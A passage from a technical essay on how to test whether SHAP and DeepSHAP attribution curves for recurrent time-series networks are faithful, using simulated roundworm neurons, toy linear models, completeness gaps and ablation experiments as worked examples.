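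Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about images, where integrated gradients on a linear model with random weights return a noisy copy of the image. The copy is noisy because every pixel has its own random weight, whereas a signal model applies the same weights at every time step, so the copy is clean. (Their formula contains a stray factor of ½, which would halve the sum of the attributions.)

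Zenário noticed that the AVBR curve resembled the current into AVBR, even though the roundworm networks are not linear. An untrained GRU would probably produce something similar. With small random weights, its update gates are close to σ(0) = 0.5, so the hidden state loses about half of its content at every step and retains only the last few inputs. Because the pulses and ramps last for hundreds of steps, attribution curves for such a network should look like the input currents, with roughly half of them upside down. The voltage of DB1 depends on the AVB currents in the simulation, so some of these curves could follow the voltage quite well even though the network is untrained.

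If a curve differs in shape from its input, for example because the response is delayed or levels off, something other than the input must have caused the difference. These differences are the more interesting part of an overlay, but they are hard to see when both signals consist of a few broad bumps.

### Chance correlation between smooth signals

Slow signals can also match when neither influences the other. Suppose one current switches on after 400 of 1,000 steps and stays on, and an unrelated one does the same after 600 steps. Their correlation is 0.67. In a significance test that assumes the 1,000 steps are independent observations, this would be overwhelming evidence of a connection, even though each signal changes only once.

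We can correct for this by estimating how many independent observations the record is worth. Take two unrelated series with mean zero and variance one, so that their correlation is roughly the average of the *n* products *x*ₜ*y*ₜ. Let *r* be the correlation between neighbouring values in each series (the lag-one autocorrelation), and let the correlation between values *k* steps apart be *r*ᵏ. Products that are *k* steps apart then have a correlation of *r*ᵏ · *r*ᵏ = *r*²ᵏ, and for a long record the variance of their average is

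$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} r^{2k}\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r^2}{1-r^2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}$$

Independent observations would give a variance of 1/*n*, so *n*_eff is the effective sample size. For 1,000 steps:

| Lag-one autocorrelation *r* | Effective sample size | Correlation needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 |
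| 0.99 | 10 | 0.63 |

An *r* of 0.99 is not extreme. A current that alternates between two levels and switches only five times in 1,000 steps has an *r* of about 1 − 2 · 5/1,000 = 0.99, provided that it spends equal time at each level. The roundworm signals may well be this smooth, in which case a correlation of 0.5 between a curve and the output would be unremarkable. (With only ten effective observations, the formula is a rough guide.)

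If *r* is below 1, a longer record helps, because the correlation between two unrelated series of this kind approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, according to *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023). As *r* approaches 1, the effective sample size approaches zero. The limiting case is a random walk, which adds an independent random step to its previous value each time. The statistician Udny Yule found in 1926 that unrelated random walks often have large correlations, which he called "nonsense correlations". A longer record does not help with random walks, because the spread of these correlations does not shrink as the record grows, according to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021).

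Choosing a different coefficient is not enough either. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) addresses the same problem for rank correlations. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends it to distance correlation, a measure for detecting nonlinear relationships, and cites a simulation in which 1,000 pairs of unrelated walks produced substantial values.

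*Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) recounts that Yule also dismissed any attempt, however ingenious, to find a real-world reason for such a correlation. A real-world explanation is harder to resist when it is plausible, as with the AVB neurons' role in movement.

Looking at several curves makes accidental matches more likely. With four unrelated and independent curves, the chance that at least one passes a correctly set 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated this problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to explanations of neural networks, and adds that some effects are too large to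 be chance but no larger than those in a randomised network. Attribution curves that repeat their inputs could easily show such effects, so a study needs to check for more than chance.

### Four comparisons that a study could report

The easiest check is to plot the raw inputs over the output too, and to report their correlations beside those of the attribution curves. If an input follows the output as well as its curve does, the overlay shows a relationship that was already visible in the data without a network. The curve may still be correct, since for a linear model the correct curve is a rescaled input. If the curve follows the output clearly better than the input does, the agreement can't come entirely from the curve repeating the input.

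An untrained network gives a stricter standard. It should have the same architecture as the trained one, and the analyst should explain it with the same method and reference data. One untrained network is not enough because the signs of its curves depend on chance, so it is better to draw twenty or more sets of random weights and keep the signs. All the weights need to be random, because randomising only the final linear layer of a GRU would preserve everything the hidden units had learned, a problem Binder and colleagues describe. If the trained network's curves agree with the output more than nearly all of the untrained ones do, the agreement does not come from the inputs, the architecture and the explanation method alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends randomised networks as a general null hypothesis and suggests partly trained networks as a further one, but calls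 passing such a test a low bar.

One can measure chance agreement by comparing the curves for one sequence with the true outputs of other sequences. These outputs are just as smooth and share any trend common to all recordings, such as a drift at the start of the simulation, but they result from different currents. Zenário had ten test sequences, so each set of curves has one matching output and nine mismatched ones. By chance alone, the matching output would have the highest correlation about one time in ten. For a sharper test, one can reassign the ten outputs at random many times and compare the average correlation with the average for the correct assignment. If the correct assignment has a clearly higher average, smoothness and common trends are ruled out as the source of the agreement. The curves could still be repeating the input, because the inputs also match their own outputs best.

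Researchers with a single long recording can instead shift the attribution curve in time, moving the values that drop off the end to the beginning. This preserves the shape of the curve but breaks its alignment with the output. If large shifts often give correlations as high as the original one, smoothness is enough to explain the original correlation. The method works poorly for signals that drift or repeat regularly, and a recording equivalent to ten independent observations allows only a handful of usefully different shifts. Small shifts can also reveal that a curve is in input time. In the earlier example of a model that repeats its input one step late, a one-step shift of the curve summed over output time changes its correlation with the output from −1 to 1.

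### A wrong explanation that passes

The copying explanation, which gives each input a fixed share of the predicted output, passes the randomisation test because changing the weights changes the output and therefore every share of it. For example, the earlier model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ had the output 3, −1, 1, −3. If randomising the weights gives −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the same inputs produce the output 1, 3, −3, −1.

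| Explanation | Curve | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | *x*₁ | 2, −2, 2, −2 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1 |
| Exact | *x*₂ | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 1 |
| Copying | *x*₁ | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.1, 0.3, −0.3, −0.1 | 0 |
| Copying | *x*₂ | 2.7, −0.9, 0.9, −2.7 | 0.9, 2.7, −2.7, −0.9 | 0 |

If we judge each curve separately, the copying explanation gets a perfect score and the exact one fails, because each exact curve keeps the shape of its input and changes only in size or sign. If we compare all eight values of an explanation at once, as is usual for the pixels of an image, the correlation is 0 for both. This is fairer to the exact explanation, but it still doesn't distinguish the two.

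The copying explanation also does well in all four comparisons if the trained network is accurate. Its curves follow the true output better than the raw inputs do because they have the shape of the network's prediction. For an untrained network, the curves copy an output that usually matches the true one poorly. They fit the output of their own sequence better than the outputs of other sequences, and fit it worse after a large shift in time. The comparisons can show that a curve's agreement with the output depends on what the network has learned, but not that the curve belongs to the input named in the legend.

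## What agreement can support

Checking whether attribution curves agree with the output can expose some software faults. If a fault shuffles the time steps of a curve or sets all its values to zero, the curve will not follow the output, and a reader will probably notice. Some versions of the comparison can reveal much more. The easiest improvement is to use the predicted output instead of the true one, and to subtract one curve from the other instead of comparing them by eye.

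### Checking that the curves add up

By completeness, the attribution curves should sum to the predicted output minus the baseline at every step. The completeness gap is the amount by which they miss:

$$\delta(t) = \sum_j p_j(t) - \big[f(t) - b(t)\big]$$

Let *p*ⱼ(*t*) be the curve of input *j*, summed over input steps, *f*(*t*) the predicted output and *b*(*t*) the baseline. If a method guarantees completeness, the curves should add up to *f*(*t*) − *b*(*t*), and a gap larger than rounding error means the calculation went wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the correct curves.

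A correlation coefficient can miss errors of scale, so it can't replace subtracting the correct total from the summed attributions. In the toy model 3*a* + *b*, the correct total, which is the predicted output minus the baseline, was −4, 2, 4, −2. If a fault halved both attribution curves, they would sum to −2, 1, 2, −1. This sum has a correlation of 1 with the correct total, but subtracting the correct total from it leaves a gap of 2, −1, −2, 1. Using the true output instead of the predicted output would mix the model's prediction errors into the gap.

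*DeepCSHAP* (2024), which adapts DeepSHAP to networks that calculate with complex numbers, sets a good example by reporting the average absolute gap beside the average absolute output. For images of handwritten digits, these are 0.0000098 and 39.21. For a signal, however, comparing the gap with the average output can be misleading. If an output varies between 99 and 101, a gap of 0.5 is only 0.5% of the average but a quarter of the range. It is better to divide the root-mean-square gap by the standard deviation of *f* − *b*, which gives 50% for the halved curves, and to report the largest gap and when it occurs. It also helps to check each reference sample separately where possible, because gaps of +0.5 with one sample and −0.5 with another cancel in the average.

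Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist on which authors state which mathematical properties their attributions satisfy and how they aggregated the values before plotting them. For DeepSHAP on a recurrent network, a measured gap would be better evidence for the first item than a citation.

DeepSHAP applies an older method, DeepLIFT, to each reference sample, and general descriptions of DeepLIFT tend to promise completeness without exceptions. Lundberg and Lee do so, as does *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review for researchers in fluid dynamics. But Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that DeepLIFT loses this property when a network multiplies signals by one another, as recurrent networks with gates do. Their example is the function

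$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). Both factors are 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT works out how much each factor changed and multiplies this by the actual value of the other factor:

| Input | Change in its factor | Value of the other factor | Attribution |
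|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attributions sum to 2, twice the change in the output. Exact SHAP values would be ½ each, because the output rises only once both inputs are known. A program can avoid the error by computing exact SHAP values for every multiplication, so the example does not show that all DeepSHAP software fails on a GRU. Ancona and colleagues found in experiments that DeepLIFT did not produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with such multiplications.

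The SHAP library has also had problems with recurrent layers, which its maintainers discuss in *WIP* (work in progress), a code change proposed on GitHub for TensorFlow networks. One maintainer writes that whether the SHAP values sum correctly depends heavily on the input, and that many users have complained about incorrect sums. When a user reported zero gradients for an LSTM, another type of gated recurrent network, the maintainer found that the SHAP values were all zero too. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no fix for recurrent layers from December 2023 to May 2026. The library can check the sum automatically, but users can turn the check off. A developer who did this in another package's tests noted on GitHub that the values might then be inaccurate.

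Measuring the gap is a good way to catch such faults. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide from tangermeme, a software package for analysing DNA sequences, computes attributions for a network that predicts where a protein binds. When the software mistook one nonlinear layer for a linear one, the gaps for 20 reference sequences ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. After a correction, they fell to about 0.0000001. The guide also describes a false alarm. Another package reported gaps between 2 and 4 although its attributions were correct, because it measured the gap after an adjustment specific to DNA that changes the sum of the attributions.

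In describing the DeepSHAP calculation, Zenário presents the correct sum as a property of the method and does not give a measured gap. The reports about other recurrent networks don't show that the roundworm curves miss their total, but they make the gap worth measuring, which would take little computation once the SHAP values exist.

A wrong division of the total leaves no gap, so the swapped, copying and noise explanations of 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ would all pass.

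### How far agreement should raise confidence

Suppose that before seeing the overlay, we think a set of curves has a 50% chance of being faithful and a 40% chance of being complete but wrongly assigned, like the swapped curves. The remaining 10% is the chance that the curves are noise, meaning here that they neither sum to the output nor have anything to do with it. Suppose also that faithful curves and wrongly assigned ones both agree with the output 95% of the time, and that noise agrees 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities after we see agreement:

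| Explanation | Before | Chance of agreement | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Complete but wrongly assigned | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.44 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.86. Agreement nearly rules out noise, but it raises the probability that the curves are faithful only from 0.50 to 0.55. The ratio of the probability that they are faithful to the probability that they are wrongly assigned stays at 5 to 4, so even if noise never agreed with the output, the probability that they are faithful would be only 5/9, or about 0.56.

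A lack of agreement would be more informative, so an overlay is more useful for detecting a problem than for confirming that the curves are faithful. Without agreement, the products become 0.025, 0.020 and 0.095, so the probability of noise rises from 0.10 to 0.68 and the probability of faithful curves falls to 0.18.

These numbers are only assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- If noise is a serious possibility, agreement is worth more. With starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it raises "faithful" from 0.30 to 0.57. Someone running new software on an unusual network for the first time may well be in this position.
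- If wrongly assigned curves agreed only half of the time, "faithful" would rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The earlier examples give little reason to expect this, since the copying explanation followed the output better than the exact one did.
- If faithful curves agreed only 60% of the time, as might happen when a network subtracts noise that two inputs share, agreement would lower "faithful" from 0.50 to 0.44.

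The completeness gap makes most of this evidence redundant. If the gap is close to zero, we can already rule out noise, which leaves a probability of 0.56 that the curves are faithful and 0.44 that they are wrongly assigned. Both kinds agree with the output equally often, so looking at the overlay doesn't change these probabilities. We need a test that wrongly assigned curves usually fail. If faithful curves passed it 90% of the time and all others 20% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that the curves are faithful from 0.55 to 0.85.

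### Different inputs for different neurons

Zenário's plots show which neurons' curves are largest for each output, as well as whether some curve follows it. The AVB curves are largest for the motor neurons DB1 and VB1, and the PLM curves are largest for LUAL and PVR. All four networks received the same currents, so the difference can't come from the inputs alone. The currents into the AVB neurons went up to 2.3 nanoamperes, and those into the PLM neurons only up to 1.4. If the curves just reflected the size of the currents, the AVB pair would probably have the largest curves for all four outputs.

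For the motor neurons, the pattern also fits the anatomy. The anatomy shaped the simulation that produced the network's training data, and DeepSHAP explained the network, so a match between the curves and the anatomy supports the network and the explanation together. Suppose that the network for DB1 has a 90% chance of relying mainly on the AVB inputs, as it should, and that the explanation independently has a 50% chance of being faithful. Suppose also that an unfaithful explanation is equally likely to pick either of the two pairs.

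| Network relies on AVB | Explanation is faithful | Before | Chance that AVB stands out | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Yes | No | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

When the AVB pair stands out, the probability that the explanation is faithful rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and the probability that the network relies on AVB rises from 0.90 to 0.96. If the PLM pair had stood out instead, the two probabilities would have fallen to 0.22 and 0.77, and a reader could not have told from the plot whether the network or the explanation was at fault.

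The coin-toss assumption is generous because the AVB currents and the voltage of DB1 are related in the data. An explanation that reflects the data rather than the network would therefore usually pick the AVB pair too. If it did so 95% of the time when the network relies on AVB, the probability that the explanation is faithful would fall slightly, to 0.49. Matches for all four output neurons are not four independent pieces of evidence, because they come from the same method and the same simulation.

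Prior knowledge can also fit different explanations. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2026), Hertel, Pütz and colleagues use it to judge explanations of forecasts of German electricity demand. Their own model, SHAPformer, relies most on past demand, while the explanations of a standard model emphasise the hour and the day of the week. The researchers consider both reasonable ways to forecast demand. SHAPformer also treats low demand as normal for December and ordinary working days as exceptions, which they call unexpected but plausibly attribute to the long holiday season. They may be right in every case, but a check that accepts two different rankings and an unexpected result would rarely reject a wrong explanation.

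For a stricter check, researchers could use the map of the worm's wiring to write down which inputs should matter most for each output before calculating any SHAP values. This would prevent them from rationalizing the results afterward, but it would still test the network and the SHAP explanation together.

### Comparing a curve with a known contribution

The whole output is the wrong thing to compare a single curve with, because it contains the contributions of all the inputs. If we know what one input contributes, we can compare its curve with that. In the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, the known contributions are 2*x*₁ and *x*₂. Here are the four earlier explanations again, with the correlations for the curves of *x*₁ and *x*₂ in that order:

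| Explanation | Correlations with the whole output | Correlations with the known contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.894 and 0.447 | 1 and 1 |
| Swapped | 0.447 and 0.894 | 0 and 0 |
| Copying | 1 and 1 | 0.894 and 0.447 |
| Noise | 0 and 0.913 | 0 and 0.408 |

The exact explanation now ranks first, and the swapped one fails completely. The copying explanation still scores 0.894 for *x*₁, because *x*₁ contributes most of the output. A high correlation is therefore more convincing when the known contribution is a small part of the output.

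Real data rarely come with known contributions, but researchers can add one. Zhao and Ma (2025) did this in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, using 70 series of daily Walmart sales, each covering one department of one store. They wanted to explain forecasts by AutoGluon, which combines many different forecasting models. Because the combination was too varied for one explanation method, they trained a surrogate built from decision trees to imitate AutoGluon's forecasts and calculated SHAP values for the surrogate.

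To test the SHAP values, they added an invented price effect to the sales data. In the paper's illustration, raising a price from $10 to $11 lowers demand by 10 units, so 102 sales in a day become 92. After they retrained the surrogate on the altered data, the SHAP values of price had a correlation of 0.961 with the effect they had added.

This is much better evidence than agreement with total sales would be, since a price curve that followed sales would be unlikely to match the price effect so closely. But a correlation does not test the size of the SHAP values, and Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the scales in their plot differ, which they attribute to how they constructed the known effect. The raw price might also have correlated strongly with the known effect. For one product in the illustration, prices of $19, $20 and $21 change demand by +5, 0 and −5, so the price curve turned upside down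 would match perfectly. With many products at different prices, the match would be looser.

More importantly, the experiment tested the surrogate, not AutoGluon, and the surrogate may respond correctly to price even if AutoGluon doesn't. Zhao and Ma also caution that success with one added effect does not guarantee success with the original inputs, especially where inputs interact.

When the surrogate and AutoGluon disagree, an optional adjustment multiplies all SHAP values by one factor so that they sum to AutoGluon's forecast minus the baseline. Its proposers acknowledge that it has no theoretical support. If the baseline is 10, the surrogate predicts 11 and AutoGluon predicts 9, the factor is −1, and every SHAP value changes sign. The adjustment forces the completeness gap to zero, so the gap is no longer a useful diagnostic.

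SHAPformer allows a more thorough test. It is a transformer neural network trained with parts of its input hidden, so it can forecast from incomplete inputs without replacement values for the missing parts. Hertel and colleagues sort the inputs into groups, such as one day of past values or the temperature, and run the network on every possible selection of groups, which gives exact SHAP values for the groups. Their artificial dataset has 14 groups, so this means 2¹⁴ = 16,384 selections.

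Hertel and colleagues generated this dataset from a known process with daily, weekly and yearly cycles, holidays, and two noise inputs that have no effect. They then applied SHAP to the process itself, which gave a known contribution for every input group at every step. For comparison, they trained a standard transformer and explained it with three common approximations of SHAP. SHAPformer and the standard transformer had almost the same forecast error (0.060 and 0.059).

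| Explanation | Average error in overall importance (percentage points) | Average error in individual SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| Standard transformer, WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| Standard transformer, PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| Standard transformer, KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 |

Unlike a correlation, these errors depend on the height of each curve. SHAPformer also assigned almost no importance to the two noise inputs. PermutationSHAP did equally well, but WindowSHAP and KernelSHAP assigned them some importance.

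### When the model has not learned the known effect

The SHAPformer results don't show that the other three explanations are less faithful, because the comparison changes the network as well as the explanation method. The standard transformer may have learned to forecast in a different way, in which case a correct explanation of it should differ from the process that generated the data. Faber and co-authors raised this objection to ground-truth comparisons in 2021, arguing that a model may not use the ground truth that researchers build into the data.

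Suppose that the known price effect on three days is −10, 0 and 10, but the model has learned only −4, 0 and 4. A faithful curve then has an average error of 4, while an unfaithful one that shows −10, 0, 10 has an error of zero. (A correlation would not notice the difference, since it is 1 in both cases.)

Something like this may have happened in SHAPformer, whose SHAP values understate the effect of the month. Since these values are exact for the network, the most likely explanation is that the network learned too weak an effect. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the effect was hard to learn because it was about as small as the noise in the data. The curves for the month would then describe the network correctly, even though they understate the effect in the data.

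Hertel and colleagues note that their known contributions assume the model has learned the true process, and that faithful explanations of other models will differ. The known contributions also account for the fact that one input can reveal another, as when a change in the day of the week reveals the hour. PermutationSHAP fills in missing inputs as if they were independent, so part of its error may come from calculating a different quantity. Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data because it learns to use whichever of several related inputs is available. Their results on one artificial dataset support this, except for the month.

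The objection is much weaker if researchers first confirm that the model has learned the added effect. In the roundworm study, they could add a fifth input of random pulses, unrelated to the four currents, and add a small, delayed copy of it to the simulated voltage. After retraining the network, they would change the pulses and check whether the predicted voltage moved by the right amount at the right time. If it did, the fifth attribution curve should have a known shape and height at every step. This would test DeepSHAP on a GRU of the same kind, but not on the original network, whose AVB and PLM curves could still be wrong.

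## Removing an input and measuring the change

To test the curves of the original network, one can take an input away and see what the network does without it. Ablation has four steps:

1. Run the network on a test sequence and keep the predicted output.
2. Replace one input with something uninformative, such as zeros, and leave the others alone.
3. Run the same network again, without retraining it.
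4. Subtract the new output from the old one at every step, and compare this drop with the drop that the explanation implies.

If an attribution curve shows what an input adds to the prediction, then removing the input should lower the prediction by the height of the curve. In the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, setting *x*₁ to zero changes the output from 3, −1, 1, −3 to 1, 1, −1, −1. The drop is 2, −2, 2, −2, where a negative drop is a rise. The four explanations of this model implied the following:

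| Explanation | Implied drop without *x*₁ | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 |
| Swapped | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.24 |
| Copying | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 1.80 |
| Noise | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2.24 |

One extra run of the model exposes all three wrong explanations, including the copying explanation, whose curves followed the output perfectly.

### Change in output or loss of accuracy

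*Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, work by removing inputs. They differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. The main behaviours to measure are the prediction and its error. The two can lead to very different explanations when a model relies on an input that makes its predictions worse.

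Take the earlier case in which the true output equals *x*₁ but the model computes *x*₁ + *x*₂:

| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | True output | Predicted output | Prediction without *x*₁ | Prediction without *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Removing either input moves the prediction by 1 at every step, so the model relies equally on both. But the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2 without *x*₁ and falls from 1 to 0 without *x*₂. Someone who looked only for a loss of accuracy would conclude that *x*₂ doesn't matter to the model, and would wrongly treat its large attribution curve as a flaw in the explanation. The change in output is therefore the right measure of faithfulness, though the change in error is useful for deciding which inputs to keep.

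For an accurate model the two measures nearly coincide, because almost all of the error after the removal comes from the removal. Zenário's comparison of the ablated predictions with the true output therefore probably did little harm. The lack of numbers is a bigger problem. The AVBR curve for DB1 is about 0.2 at step 200, which implies a specific change in the predicted voltage, and we can't confirm that change from a verdict such as "terrible".

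### Why removing pairs adds information

As the sickness score showed, even exact SHAP values can fail to match the effect of removing one input. Consider two models, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) and *x*₁ · *x*₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0:

| | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | *x*₁ · *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only one known | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
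| Drop when either input is missing | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both are missing | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of each input | ½ | ½ |

For the maximum, an input adds 1 on its own and 0 when the other is known. For the product, it adds 0 on its own and 1 when the other is known, so its average contribution is ½ in both cases. Removing a single input measures only what it adds when the other is known. Sarpong and Commey describe this kind of ablation as a Shapley calculation that uses one group of known inputs and ignores the other groups. A SHAP value can therefore differ from the result of a single ablation because of how the inputs combine, even when the SHAP value is correct.

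In the maximum, each input is a backup for the other, so an analyst who removed them one at a time would see no change and might conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both shows that this is false. Subtracting the two separate drops from the joint drop gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the maximum, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the product, and 0 for a model that only adds its inputs. When the drops are positive, a positive result means that the inputs can stand in for each other, and a negative result means that they depend on each other.

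Zenário removed neurons in pairs, suspecting that good predictions might depend on a particular pair and that removing one neuron would not reveal this. If the drops were measured numerically instead of judged by eye, one could calculate the difference for each pair at every time step. This would be especially interesting for VB1, which has no single decisive input.

If a model has only two inputs, removing both can't test how the SHAP values divide the total, because by completeness the values must add up to the joint drop. If it has four inputs, removing two is a real test. The explanation implies that the output will drop by the sum of the pair's two curves, and completeness does not guarantee this.

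### What to put in the place of a removed input

Zero is a natural replacement value for a current, since a neuron that nobody stimulates receives none. Zeroing AVBR shows what the network would predict if the experimenter had left that neuron alone. But DeepSHAP measured its values against 20 training sequences in which the currents were often on. The toy model 3*a* + *b*, in which *a* averages 1, shows what this does to the comparison:

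| Step | *a* | Drop when *a* is set to 0 | SHAP value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The two columns always differ by 3, which is the weight of *a* times its average. Both are correct, but an analyst who expected them to match would wrongly reject the explanation.

The same thing could happen in the roundworm study. After the current into AVBR switches off at step 200, its attribution curve for DB1 falls to about −0.15. Zeroing the current only while it is already off would change nothing, so this ablation can neither confirm nor refute the negative values.

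It also suggests a simpler explanation for the VB1 results, where removing AVBL hurt the predictions early in the sequence but not later. Zenário notes that much of the AVBL current in the plotted sequence is zero, so removing it can change the output only during and after the pulses. The pattern may therefore reflect when the current was on rather than when the network relies on that input.

In a nonlinear model, the replacement value can reverse the ranking of the inputs. Suppose the model is min(*x*₁, 1) + ½*x*₂, with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. Setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by ½. If the replacement values are instead 1.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, replacing *x*₁ changes nothing, because min(*x*₁, 1) is 1 at both 1.5 and 2, while replacing *x*₂ still lowers the output by ½. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that removal-based rankings of explanation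 methods are similarly sensitive to the replacement value.

Other replacements have their own problems:

- *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) fills removed parts of a signal with the input's average over the reference data. For the roundworm this would be a steady, moderate current, which is unlike the pulses and ramps that the networks saw in training.
- Blurring often stands in for removal in images, but *Explaining by Removing* points out that it leaves large objects such as mountains in place. Smoothing a current would likewise leave most of a ramp that lasts hundreds of steps.
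- *GRAIL* (2026) uses a generator that fills the gap with realistic values, given the rest of the input. If *x*₂ is a copy of *x*₁, such a generator can restore *x*₁ perfectly, and removing it will change nothing even if the model uses only *x*₁.

The best replacement input for testing SHAP values is the reference that SHAP used. This would mean replacing the AVBR current in the test sequence with the current from each of the 20 training sequences in turn, running the network each time and averaging the 20 outputs. Zeroing the current is also worth doing, because a biologist might want to know the result.

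Whatever value replaces the removed input, the altered input should resemble the network's training data. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticises removal tests for not checking this. In the roundworm study, it would be easy to check whether any training sequence goes 1,000 steps without current into AVBR. If none does, the network's response to a fully zeroed AVBR input is an extrapolation and deserves less weight.

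### Running all sixteen combinations

With only four inputs, an analyst can test every combination of known and missing inputs instead of choosing between removing single inputs and removing pairs. Each input is either known or missing, which gives 2⁴ = 16 subsets. For each subset, the network receives the actual currents of the known inputs and the currents of a reference sequence for the others. With 20 reference sequences, this takes at most 16 × 20 = 320 runs per test sequence. The actual number is slightly lower because the run with all four inputs known is the same for every reference. This is a trivial amount of computation for a network with 125 parameters.

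The results give exact SHAP values for whole inputs. In the Shapley formula with *d* = 4, the weights are:

| Other inputs already known | Number of cases | Weight of each case | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Removing AVBR alone measures only the case in the last row, which has a weight of one quarter in AVBR's SHAP value. Zenário's two experiments and the original run covered nine of the sixteen subsets, though the experiments replaced the removed inputs with zeros. The seven missing subsets are two mixed pairs, the four with a single input, and the one with no inputs.

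Every run returns an output for all 1,000 steps, so the calculation produces four exact curves. One can plot them over the DeepSHAP curves if the DeepSHAP values are sums over input steps. A clear difference would suggest that DeepSHAP has divided a correct total wrongly, an error that cannot be found from the completeness gap or from agreement with the output.

However, a difference can also arise without any fault in the attributions, because DeepSHAP treats every input at every time step as a separate contributor, 4,000 in all. Summing their values over time is not the same as making a whole input known at once. Suppose a model returns *a*₁ · *a*₂ · *b*, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the values of input *a* at two time steps and *b* is another input. All three equal 1 and the reference is zero.

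- If the three values become known separately, whichever comes last gets all the credit. Each therefore has a SHAP value of ⅓, and summing over time gives ⅔ to *a* and ⅓ to *b*.
- If both values of *a* become known together, there are only two contributors, and *a* and *b* get ½ each.

Both calculations are correct and complete. *The Shapley group value* (2014) develops the theory for groups that act as a unit, and *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two calculations agree under conditions that make a group add the same amount whatever else is known. The example doesn't meet those conditions, because *a* adds 1 when *b* is known and nothing when it isn't.

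The sixteen subsets help distinguish the two explanations. If AVBR adds about the same amount in all eight cases, interactions between inputs are probably too weak to account for a large difference, and the error is more likely in DeepSHAP. This isn't conclusive, because the runs never mix known and missing steps of the same input.

We can also score the DeepSHAP curves directly against the subsets. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) does this for a different kind of model, sampling 10,000 random groups of inputs and measuring how well the summed attributions predict the actual change for each group. With four inputs, sampling is unnecessary. But a perfect score is impossible when inputs interact. For max(*x*₁, *x*₂), the SHAP values imply that *x*₁ alone contributes ½, when it actually contributes 1. The squared errors for the two single-input cases add up to 0.5, and an uneven split of 0.7 and 0.3 raises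 the total to 0.58. The score of the exact SHAP values is therefore a fairer target for DeepSHAP than a perfect score.

### Testing when an input matters

Removing a whole input and reporting one result per input tests how the attributions rank the inputs, but not their timing. Shuffling the time steps of an attribution curve would leave its overall size, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. Recording the drop at each output step is better because it shows at which steps the prediction depends on the input, though not which part of the input was responsible.

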